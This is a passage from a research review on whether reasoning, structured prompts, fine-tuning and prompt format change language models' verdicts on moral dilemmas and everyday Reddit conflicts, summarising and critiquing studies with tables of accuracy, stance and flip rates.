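In Madur's results, models that reasoned more did not always change more verdicts. Qwen and DeepSeek reasoned most and changed their verdicts most often, and Claude reasoned least and changed only one. But Gemini also changed only one, although it used 16 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude.

Five models are too few to establish such a pattern. Randomly assigning the five flip rates to the models would produce a ranking that matches the ranking by reasoning tokens at least this well about once in 15 tries. More importantly, the models differ in many ways besides how long they reason. Qwen may have flipped more because more of its instant verdicts were close calls, or because its training made its direct and reasoned answers less alike. Testing 50 models this way would not fully solve the problem, because models that reason longer may share other features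 too. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires varying the amount of it within a single model.

The amount of reasoning is hard to control because the settings that companies offer don't set it directly. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested the effort setting on arithmetic and logic tasks and found that it barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic. The setting worked more like an upper limit than an instruction to think for a certain time. Huang also found a mismatch between the effort requested and the reasoning done on moral dilemmas. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna did none on about 60%.

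Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels, giving it 18 workplace dilemmas, such as a conflict between honesty and tact, 40 times each per level. Their measure of how consistently the model chose the same option stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1. This shows little about the effect of reasoning, because the model never reasoned at the two lowest levels and did so on only 22% of calls at the highest. The measure would also miss a complete reversal, since a model that always chose honesty at low effort and always chose tact at high effort would score 1 both times.

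In another batch, Won and colleagues wrote the prompts in Korean and explicitly turned thinking on, and the same model reasoned on 68% of calls at maximum effort. The name of a setting is therefore a poor guide to how much the model reasoned, and researchers need to report how many tokens it used.

The best evidence that the amount matters comes from the three OpenAI models that Huang tested at three effort levels. The average stance rose at each step in every one of them:

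| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Claude Sonnet 5 almost never reasoned at low effort, but its average still differed by 0.02 from its average with no reasoning. This gives a rough idea of how much the average can move from other causes, and all but the last step for GPT-5.5 are at least three times as large.

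The steps in effort still don't show how many tokens it takes to shift a verdict. Luna reasoned on only about 40% of calls at low effort, so its average at that setting mixes reasoned and direct answers. The rise from no reasoning to low effort may come entirely from the calls where it reasoned, and the rise from low to high may occur because it reasoned more often rather than because longer reasoning had a stronger effect. Comparing short and long reasoning among only the calls with reasoning would help, but that comparison could be biased because a model may reason longer on harder questions.

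Limiting the length of the reasoning directly avoids this difficulty. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether two openly available models, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B, would break a moral norm under pressure. The researchers had the models think first about what was at stake, and forced an answer once the reasoning reached a set number of tokens. They also included a control that Madur's study lacks, a task of the same length with no moral content. Moral reasoning moved the choices further toward the models' own stated judgments than the control task did, so the extra text alone can't explain the whole effect.

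Even 64 tokens of reasoning made one of the models about 20 percentage points less likely to break the norm. But raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens left the decision unchanged in 12 of 16 scenarios, and the other four did not all change in the same direction. These models were prompted to reason, and they chose an action instead of judging someone else's dilemma, so the result may not carry over to thinking modes. If it does, the first few dozen tokens could matter more than the next thousand, and Claude's average of 33 tokens in Madur's test may have been enough to change a verdict.

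## Prompting or fine-tuning a model to reason about moral cases

A thinking mode leaves the content of the reasoning up to the model, but a prompt can specify it in advance, for example by telling the model to look for exceptions to a rule or to argue against its first answer. Researchers were testing such prompts before any company sold a reasoning-trained model. Most measured accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the answer they counted as correct.

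### Step-by-step prompts and counterfactual questions

*Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) used the Moral Scenarios test, part of a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions. Each question briefly describes two actions, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs. The model has to say whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. There are four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%.

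Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question lowered the accuracy of Flan-PaLM 540B, a standard Google model, from 57% to 53%, although the same words often help models with mathematics.

The paper's own method, called thought experiments, has five steps. The model poses counterfactual questions about the scenarios (what if the facts had been different?), answers them, and writes several summaries of whether the narrator did something wrong. It then picks the best summary and uses it to answer the original question. This raised accuracy to 66%.

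| Method | Single answer | Majority of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.1% | 54.0% |
| Step by step | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| Thought experiments | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| Direct answer, with five examples | 68.0% | 64.3% |
| Step by step, with five worked examples | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| Thought experiments, with five worked examples | 72.7% | 80.5% |

When the prompt included no examples, thought experiments beat the other methods by 9 to 16 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning also did well when the researchers added five examples with reasoning they had written themselves. The drop from 57% to 53% is therefore not a general effect of reasoning before answering.

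Some of the errors may have had little to do with morality. In one question, the narrator writes answers on a test and cuts many children's hair, neither of which is wrong. Ma and colleagues print five step-by-step answers to this question, all of them incorrect. In two, the model reasoned that cutting the hair was fine but then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning. The last step of the thought-experiment method spells out the options more fully ("Scenario 1 is wrong, Scenario 2 is wrong"), which should make this slip less likely and may account for part of the gain.

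The model also made up facts when it answered its own questions, including that the narrator was a hairdresser and that the children were happy with the result. This is a sensible way to fill in a vague story, but in a sacrificial dilemma an invented fact, such as the person on the footbridge agreeing to die, could decide the verdict by turning the dilemma into a different case.

### Prompts about exceptions to rules

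Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, wrote prompts for a different task, predicting when people would accept breaking a rule. They collected 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. Among respondents in the United States, for example, 88% said that a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may order without waiting in line, but only 5% said that someone whose flight leaves in three hours may skip to the front. Most people accepted breaking the rule in 58 of the 148 cases.

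The prompts follow a theory from cognitive science on which people judge exceptions by asking what a rule is for. The model answers a series of questions, and each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Applied to the diabetic customer, the different kinds of prompt look roughly like this:

| Kind of prompt | What the model has to answer after reading the story |
|---|---|
| Direct | Is it OK for the customer to order without waiting? |
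| Step by step | Is it OK for the customer to order without waiting? Let's think step by step. |
| Thought experiment | What moral questions arise if the facts are different? What are the answers? In light of them, did the customer do something wrong, and why? |
| Rule exception | What is the purpose of waiting in line? Does ordering first go against that purpose? Who benefits, who loses, and by how much? Considering all this, is it OK to break the rule? |

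With the rule-exception prompts, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, improved only from 64% to 66% accuracy. Answering "no" every time would have scored 61%. Jin and colleagues emphasise a larger gain, from 54 to 64, in the F1 score, which is lower when a model does badly on one of the two answers, even if it does well on the other.

The prompts made InstructGPT only slightly more accurate but much more likely to accept breaking a rule. Without them, 98.5% of its errors were cases where it stuck to a rule that most people would break. With them, the share was 67%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the model accepted breaking the rule in about 7 of the 148 cases without the prompts and about 41 with them. Of the roughly 34 additional cases, its verdict agreed with the human majority in about 18 and disagreed in about 16.

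A better grasp of the rules probably did not cause this change. InstructGPT's answers to the intermediate question of whether an action fitted the rule's purpose were about as accurate as guessing. The series of questions about exceptions may instead have suggested that an exception was appropriate.

### Structured prompts and fine-tuning

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) reports a larger comparison of 12 openly available models, with 3 to 123 billion parameters, on four datasets. In the baseline condition, the models gave only a label, such as "support" or "oppose". In another condition, they wrote free-form reasoning before giving the label.

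The structured prompts were of two types. Some combined one of four lists of values with one of eight ethical theories, and told the model to analyse the case using each in turn. Others set out a procedure, such as weighing risks against benefits or considering the view of everyone affected. The researchers tried all of these on two models and then ran the best of each type on all 12 models.

The best combination joined Schwartz's value system, a list of ten values such as benevolence and security, with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and relationships. The best procedure was first-principles reasoning, in which the model breaks the situation down into basic truths and builds a conclusion from them. The average gains in accuracy over giving only a label were:

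| Prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning, then label | 3.6 |
| Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 |
| First-principles reasoning | 7.3 |

On average, then, the values and the theory added almost nothing to free-form reasoning. But on one dataset, which tests judgments about duties, eight of the 12 models were less accurate with the care-ethics prompt than with free-form reasoning. Telling a model to think about relationships may lead it to give less weight to the obligations that determine the correct label.

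It is unclear exactly which prompt the models received in the first-principles condition, which did best. The prompt that Chakraborty and colleagues print for it includes the correct label, although they write that the models had to work out the label themselves. The printed version is probably a mistake, since the models scored only between 54% and 79% in this condition and should have done far better if the prompt had included the answers.

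One of the four datasets appears to be Jin and colleagues' collection, since it has 148 cases about the same three rules. The 12 models averaged 58% on it when they gave only a label, 62% with free-form reasoning and 67% with first principles. Answering "no" every time scores 61%, so even with the best prompt, these much newer models did only six points better than that.

The researchers also tested whether a small model could learn to reason like a large one. They had two large models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, write reasoning for thousands of training cases, then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on their output. The small model's accuracy rose on all three datasets, and it rose most when the large models had reasoned from first principles.

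This result doesn't show that the reasoning caused the small model's improvement. The large models were given the correct label for every case and only had to justify it, so the small model learned from the correct labels as well as from the reasoning. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning another copy of the small model on the labels alone.

### Accuracy on a label and verdicts on a dilemma

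The largest of the four datasets, Value Kaleidoscope, shows why such gains reveal little about whether a model will judge an action right or wrong. Each item pairs a situation with a value, and the model has to say whether the value supports or opposes the action. In the switch case, the correct label is "support" when the value is the preservation of life and "oppose" when it is autonomy.

In the examples that Chakraborty and colleagues print, Llama 3.2 3B got two items about pulling a lever wrong before fine-tuning. It answered "oppose" for the preservation of life and "support" for autonomy. After fine-tuning, it reversed both answers and got both right, so it supported pulling the lever on one of the two items each time. These answers don't show what the model would say if someone simply asked whether to pull the lever.

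Contested dilemmas have no correct label, so accuracy can't be measured on them. A researcher can still record whether the model approves of sacrificing one person to save others more often after reasoning, and compare its answers with what most people say. But a prompt that improves accuracy on clear cases could make the model more or less likely to approve of the sacrifice in the footbridge case, and the accuracy score would not show which.

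### Discussion among several models

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tests whether group discussion makes models' verdicts more or less utilitarian. The study had two or three copies of the same model discuss a dilemma for six rounds and try to agree. It compared their ratings with those of a single model that reflected on the case alone. The ratings measured how acceptable the model found breaking a moral rule for the greater good, from 1 (fully unacceptable) to 7 (fully acceptable). The six models included two reasoning-trained ones, QwQ and Qwen3-32B.

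Discussion made the ratings more utilitarian in personal dilemmas like the footbridge case, but made no significant difference in impersonal ones like the switch case. The estimated effect in personal dilemmas was 0.594 on a log-odds scale, so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by *e*^0.594, or about 1.8. If a model alone would rate a sacrifice above 4 half the time, a group of its copies would do so about 64% of the time.

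All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was clear only in groups of three. The odds rose by a factor of about 5 for Gemma 3 and 3.4 for Qwen3. The factor was about 2 for both QwQ and the standard model Qwen 2.5 32B, which are one of Samway and colleagues' matched pairs. Reasoning training therefore seems to have made little difference to how much discussion shifted these two models.

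These are shifts in ratings, so they don't show how often a group went from rejecting a sacrifice to approving of it. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from discussion. The groups produced six rounds of text, far more than the single models did, and copies of the same model add no new information, so a single model that reconsidered its answer six times might shift as much.

Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such cases, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research with the CNI model attributed the human shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* reports that groups of models instead became either less sensitive to norms or more impartial between strangers and people close to them, depending on the model. Lower sensitivity to norms is the more worrying change, because a model could then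 also accept harm that does little good. By contrast, Ng and colleagues found that individual people who thought about reasons became more sensitive to norms.

### Reinforcement learning on moral reasoning

Fine-tuning can also reward a model for its moral reasoning or its verdicts. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained the model toward utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, for 150 steps each, and tested it on dilemmas unlike those in training. The model moved toward utilitarian or deontological answers, whichever they had rewarded. Virtue ethics was harder to teach, perhaps because it concerns a person's character and often doesn't single out one of two options.

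So reinforcement learning on moral cases doesn't inherently push a model toward utilitarian verdicts. We can't infer from this how training on mathematics and code affects moral verdicts, because nobody chooses a moral direction in that training. But a developer could use reinforcement learning on moral cases to counteract an unwanted shift, or to cause one.

The reward can favour a moral theory even when the researchers aim at good reasoning in general. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes training three models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In the condition that rewards reasoning, the total reward is

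*R* = *G* + 0.5 *J*,

where *G* is the payoff from the game and *J* is a score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives to the model's moral reasoning. One of the four things that Claude scores is consistency with deontology, so a model that reasoned well as a utilitarian would lose points. The researchers acknowledge that they have not checked Claude's scores against human judgments.

Others have tried to avoid rewarding a single verdict. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) uses detailed marking criteria, written by experts, that reward the reasoning steps and allow for more than one moral outlook. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained Google's small Gemma-4 4B to argue about 156 dilemmas from literature, using rewards generated by the model itself. According to the paper's full title, this made models "decisive but pliable", so a model can apparently learn to argue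 for its verdicts with more conviction without learning to stick to them.

### What the instruction suggests

A prompt can also imply that the model's first answer is wrong. In an informal test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered moral questions under four prompts, which told it to answer immediately, to think step by step, to play devil's advocate against its first answer, or to write an argument, challenge it and then decide. The test used 100 questions from each of three collections, ran every prompt with thinking on and off, and averaged three runs. Accuracy and the model's stated confidence tended to fall as the prompts called for more reasoning.

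The wording of the prompts explains at least part of this result, so it may not show that reasoning harms moral judgment. With an earlier, more combative version of the last prompt, the model scored about 30% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. It must have been abandoning correct answers. With gentler wording, accuracy was about 60 to 70%. The test also covers only one model, one of its three collections has no correct answers, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points could be chance.

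Comparisons of thinking modes can't reveal this kind of influence, because they leave the choice of considerations to the model. That choice can matter a lot. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the same models pulled the lever far more often when told to be guided by utilitarianism than by family loyalty. Most instructions to reason are less blunt, but even "weigh the harms and benefits" favours some considerations over others. Different instructions to reason can therefore have different effects on moral verdicts.

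To isolate the effect of reasoning itself, a researcher could give the same model several instructions of similar length that favor different verdicts. Suppose the model rejects pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma when it answers directly. If it approves of pushing him whether it is told to weigh harms and benefits or to consider each person's rights, the act of reasoning is the more likely cause. If it approves only when told to weigh harms and benefits, the experiment has mostly measured the effect of that instruction.

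## Whether reasoning makes verdicts more or less stable

A model may change its verdict when someone runs the same prompt again, rewords the dilemma, asks for the answer in a different format, or asks on a different date. A model that is stable under one of these changes may not be stable under the others. For example, a model run without randomness gives the same prompt the same answer nearly every time, but it may reverse its verdict when the user writes "oppose" instead of "approve". Reasoning could therefore improve one kind of stability and worsen another.

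In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report asking ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. Some replies argued for the sacrifice and others argued against it. They don't report whether replies also differed when the wording stayed the same, so either the wording or chance could explain the inconsistency.

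They then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each one of these replies before asking about the switch case or the footbridge case. Their analysis covers the 767 who correctly recalled what the advice was and where it came from. The advice shifted people's judgments in both cases, and in the footbridge case it changed which answer the majority gave. Yet 80% of the participants said they would have given the same answer without it.

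### Repeated runs

Pfeffer and colleagues' 1,000 replies to each prompt also show how steady GPT-4o and o1-mini were when nothing changed. If a model says yes with probability *a*, says no with probability *b* and gives a non-answer with probability *c*, two replies differ with probability 1 − (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). Applied to the published percentages, this gives:

| Chance that two replies differ | GPT-4o (standard) | o1-mini (reasoning-trained) |
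|---|---|---|
| Switch case | 66% | 2% |
| Footbridge case | 20% | 64% |

The reasoning model, o1-mini, was much steadier than GPT-4o on the switch case and much less steady on the footbridge case. The pattern holds when non-answers are excluded: GPT-4o would contradict itself 49% of the time on the switch case, where o1-mini never would, and o1-mini would contradict itself 44% of the time on the footbridge case, where GPT-4o never would. Testing only the switch case would have suggested that reasoning makes verdicts consistent.

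Repeating the same prompt is also an easy test of stability. Huang worded his rating questions in different ways and repeated each one several times. For the typical model setting, about 90% of the variation in its stance on a dilemma came from the wording and only 10% from the repeats.

### Rewording everyday conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested rewording on a much larger scale, using 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, four standard models chose one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed. Normally, they gave the verdict first and then a paragraph of explanation.

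Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, one by retelling the conflict in the third person and the other by keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon. The other six added a sentence that might make the narrator look better or worse, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

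For some of the posts, the researchers also varied the format, either asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions. The table shows how often each change flipped the verdict. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the share of posts on which three runs of the original prompt did not all produce the same verdict.

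| Model | Repeated runs | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Explanation first | System message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Of the four models, GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts across repeated runs but the least consistent when the instructions moved to the system message. Testing only repeated runs would have made it look like the most reliable model.

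Surface edits probably have a small effect on verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they flip about as many as chance does. The column for repeated runs counts a post if any of three answers differs, but each edited post got only one answer, which the researchers compared with the most common of the three original ones. When a model's answers vary between two verdicts, one new answer differs from the most common one at most two thirds as often as three answers fail to agree. Chance should therefore flip no more than about 5.5% of verdicts overall, and no more than 2.6% for GPT-4.1.

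The changes of viewpoint clearly had an effect, but other differences between the versions may account for part of it. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts across all types of rewrite. Both thought every post preserved the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in eight. The prompts for the retold versions also use different labels for the verdicts and no longer mention the forum. A model that has learned how the forum's users tend to judge may rely less on that knowledge when the prompt doesn't name the forum.

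The added sentences flipped 10.8% of verdicts, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to change her mind, which upsets her. Three of the four models blamed no one, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three models switched to blaming him.

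It isn't obvious that the models were wrong to respond to the man's certainty. The events in the story were the same, but a reader might reasonably take his certainty as a sign of how he treats his girlfriend. A reader would have no similar reason to consider the weather.

### Explaining before judging

Asking for the explanation first is the closest these standard models came to a chain of thought. It lowered the share of verdicts that put all the blame on one side from 71.0% to 67.2%, and more verdicts blamed both parties or neither. Across the two format changes in the table, 1,235 flips changed whether the narrator was at fault at all, and 76% of them cleared the narrator.

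Not all of these flips can be attributed to reasoning. Moving the instructions to the system message changed almost exactly as many verdicts without adding any reasoning. Models seem to be sensitive to format in general, and instructing them to explain first also changes the format.

Dropping the instructions, so that the model received only the post, made an even bigger difference. The models then blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% in the normal format, and gave no verdict in 21.0%. About 55% of the verdicts changed. This last figure is uncertain because another model sorted the free-form replies into the five categories, and it agreed with human annotators only about half the time. But many people probably ask for advice this way, without listing the permitted answers.

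### The same conflicts with reasoning models

If reasoning lets a model reach its own judgment of a conflict, the prompt format should affect the verdict less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They used 1,200 posts, most of them reworded, and three formats: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system message.

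They report that 19.4% of the verdicts flipped overall. The rate was 17.2% for o3-mini, 18.3% for Claude, 18.7% for R1 and 22.9% for QwQ. They compare this with 22 to 28% for the standard models and conclude that reasoning doesn't eliminate the disagreement between formats.

These figures are not directly comparable because the standard models' range comes from only 100 posts, none of them reworded. It is also unclear what the 19.4% measures. The paper's appendix lists 168 flips for the reasoning models. If those flips are 19.4% of all comparisons, there were only about 870 comparisons, but four models judging 1,200 posts in three formats should produce thousands.

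The appendix also has a better comparison, in which standard and reasoning models judge the same posts with identical prompts. The table shows how often each model gave the same verdict in all three formats.

| Standard model | Same verdict in all formats | Reasoning model | Same verdict in all formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 69.2% |
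| DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% | DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59.6% | QwQ-32B | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | o3-mini | 78.4% |

The reasoning model was more stable in every pair, but only the Claude and DeepSeek pairs share a base model. Their gains are 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, and the sampling error is roughly 2 points. The comparison also excludes unusable replies, which were more common with reasoning. R1 failed to give a usable answer 9.5% of the time when it had to explain first. If those were mostly hard cases, the table slightly overstates R1's stability. o3-mini's advantage over GPT-4.1 is far too large to be due to chance, but the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

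The gains in the matched pairs are surprisingly small. The reasoning models reason before they write either the verdict or the explanation, so the order of the two should hardly matter if the reasoning has settled the verdict. Perhaps it often hasn't, or perhaps it leads to a different verdict each time, in which case the models would disagree with themselves just as often within a single format. The researchers report this noise floor only for the standard models, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

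### Re-checking and hard cases

Three of these reasoning models show their traces. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the traces that included a re-check of the conclusion, such as the best case for the person about to be blamed or a question about whether the judgment was too harsh. On posts where a model's traces included a re-check in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on posts where its traces never included one.

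Reasoning models may be talking themselves out of their verdicts, but hard cases could easily cause both the re-checking and the flips. Similarly, when a patient's illness is hard to diagnose, doctors order more tests and change the diagnosis more often because the case is difficult, not because of the tests.

The data fit this explanation. When one model re-checked its verdict on a post, the other models did so too 85.2% of the time, so something about the post seems to prompt re-checking. Different models also agreed on 24.6% of the posts that drew a lot of re-checking, compared with 81.7% of the posts that drew little. Re-checking by one model can't cause another to disagree with it, which suggests that the disagreement also comes from the post. The researchers also think that ambiguity in the post triggers the re-checking.

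The paper is more critical of QwQ, calling its reasoning performative because it re-checked most often and changed its verdict most often. The appendix doesn't support this: all three models re-checked in 85 to 86% of traces, and R1's verdicts were less consistent across formats than QwQ's. (The main text puts the overall rate of re-checking at 45.8%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The appendix also distinguishes real reconsideration from superficial hedging. Half of Claude's traces contained real reconsideration, compared with 14% of QwQ's, and Claude's verdicts were the most stable of the three. Real reconsideration might make verdicts more stable, but three models are too few to establish that.

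A better test would interrupt the reasoning just before a re-check, force an answer, and compare it with the answer the model gives after the re-check. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) did something similar with dilemmas about honesty, forcing an answer after each sentence of reasoning. The models reached their final answer long before they stopped reasoning. If the same is true of conflicts like those on Reddit, much of the re-checking comes too late to change the verdict.

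### Yes, no and the order of the options

Even a plain yes-or-no question has a format that can sway the answer. Huang asked models both whether they approved of the cost–benefit option and whether they opposed it, and he varied whether the prompt listed "yes" or "no" first. A model's bias on these questions is

*d* = (how often it favors the option when "yes" means favoring it) − (how often it favors the option when "no" does).

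A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1. If *d*₁ is the bias with "yes" listed first and *d*₂ is the bias with "no" listed first, then

*d*₁ = ½(*d*₁ + *d*₂) + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Half the sum is the effect of the word itself, which doesn't depend on the order, and half the difference is the effect of its position in the list. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, *d*₁ was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position.

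Huang also found that the bias shrank with thinking on, by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. Reasoning helped other models only partly or not at all. At the maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position bias almost disappeared (from −0.13 to −0.02), but its bias toward the word "no" did not clearly change. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning (0.01) but more at low effort (0.19) and high effort (0.11).

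Reasoning made GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent in a way that yes-or-no questions couldn't reveal. Its score on those questions stayed close to −0.08, an apparently small bias, at every effort level. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna tended to choose whichever label meant yes, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. On the same scale, this preference fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.22 at high effort.

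The preference also depends on how one reverses the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's preference without reasoning was only 0.13, which he couldn't distinguish from zero.

### Close calls and the number of options

Flip rates above 20% seem hard to reconcile with newer results. In Madur's comparison of five models, each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, with or without thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each matched on ten pairs without thinking and nine with it, but a difference of one pair is weak evidence that thinking makes verdicts less stable.

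For simple paraphrases, the two studies agree. Across all five models and both modes, 94 of Madur's 100 comparisons matched, and the 6% mismatch rate is close to the 7.5% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for surface edits. Their higher rates came from changes of viewpoint and format, which Madur's paraphrases didn't include.

The number of possible answers explains part of those higher rates. With five verdicts to choose from, a model can switch from blaming the other party to blaming no one while still finding the narrator not at fault. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, about 55% of the flips caused by a change of viewpoint changed whether the model blamed the narrator. If the models had only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault, the flip rate would have been about 13% instead of 24.3%.

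The difficulty of the cases matters too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how undecided a model was by asking it about the same post 15 times. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*, the normalized entropy is

−(1 / log 5) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same, about 0.4 when the answers split ten to five between two verdicts, and 1 when they spread evenly over all five verdicts. A verdict with an entropy of 0.4 was about twice as likely to flip after a rewording as one with an entropy of 0.05.

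Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, while those that blamed both parties or neither flipped about half the time. (Another passage gives 30.2% for blaming neither.) More than half of the models' original verdicts blamed only the other party, but the researchers chose the 1,200 posts for the format test so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among the four main categories. The test therefore overrepresents the verdicts that flip easily, and formats probably matter less for a typical post.

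Huang's model of the yes-or-no answers suggests how reasoning fits in. If *θ* is the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to 1, the probability that it favors the cost–benefit option is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)).

Here *m* is the pull of the answer word, which helps the option in one version of the question and hurts it in the other. A small *s* means that the model's answers switch sharply from one side to the other as its stance changes. Thinking reduced both numbers for Claude Haiku 4.5. The size of *m* fell from 0.42 to 0.17, and *s* fell from 0.38 to 0.14. Putting these values into the formula shows how far apart the answers to the two versions would be:

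| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Evenly torn (*θ* = 0) | Leaning one way (*θ* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 50 points | 41 points |
| With thinking | 54 points | 15 points |

With thinking on, wording affected verdicts much less on dilemmas where the model leaned one way, but as much as it did without thinking on dilemmas where the model had no clear leaning. This result comes from only one model, and the fitted values with thinking are uncertain. If other models behave similarly, it would explain why reasoning seems to make verdicts more stable on cases like the switch case but does little for the harder Reddit conflicts. It would also mean that reasoning helps least in the cases where people are most likely to want advice.

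### The same model on different dates

Companies can change how a model runs without changing its name, as GPT-4o's shifting answers to the switch case suggested. If the model has a thinking mode, they can also change how often it reasons. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to matching prompts in June and August 2026. At the low effort setting, the model reasoned on 59% of runs in June and on none in August. Anyone who repeated a June experiment at that setting in August would have compared a mixture of reasoned and direct verdicts with direct verdicts alone.

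With thinking turned off, the model was only partly stable over the same period. The effect of option order shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. The yes-or-no bias was −0.273 both times, so tracking only that bias would have missed the change.

Some models drift less. When Huang resent identical prompts weeks later with reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 98.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, but its average stance barely moved, so most of its changes were probably noise. Huang recommends repeating some of the old prompts before combining answers from different dates.

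## What the written reasoning says and whether it drives the verdict

Companies don't always show a model's full reasoning, so researchers can't always read all of it to find out why the model changed its verdict after reasoning. In Madur's comparison of thinking modes, the DeepSeek and Qwen models returned their full reasoning, while OpenAI and Anthropic returned only summaries.

A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out a lot. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of 1,000 moral scenarios, scores a model's reasoning trace and its final response against the same list of points that experts in moral philosophy consider important. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose visible trace is probably a summary, scored 74 out of 100 for its final responses but only 36 for its traces. For the six openly available models, whose traces are complete, the gap was 5 to 21 points.

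Even a complete reasoning trace may not explain the verdict, because the model could reach its answer in some other way and then write an argument that fits it.

### Reasons given before and after the verdict

Samway and colleagues, who compared matched pairs of standard and reasoning models on self-driving car dilemmas, also studied the reasons that models gave. They collected about 425,000 responses from 85 models to 640 dilemmas. In one condition, they told standard models to think step by step and then choose whom to save. In the other, the models chose first and then explained their choice.

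The researchers read about 100 responses and identified 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, meaning based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives or the person with the most years left. They classed the other eight as deontological, including treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable, obeying the law and choosing at random.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each response and listed the reasons in order of relevance. Two graduate students labeled a sample by hand to check the model's labels, which matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1. However, one student labeled 64 responses and the other only eight. All of these responses came from the condition where models reasoned first, so the check did not cover post-hoc explanations.

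The main measure is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. It is 1 if all the reasons are consequentialist and −1 if they are all deontological.

| What the dilemmas vary | Reasoning before the verdict | Explanation after the verdict |
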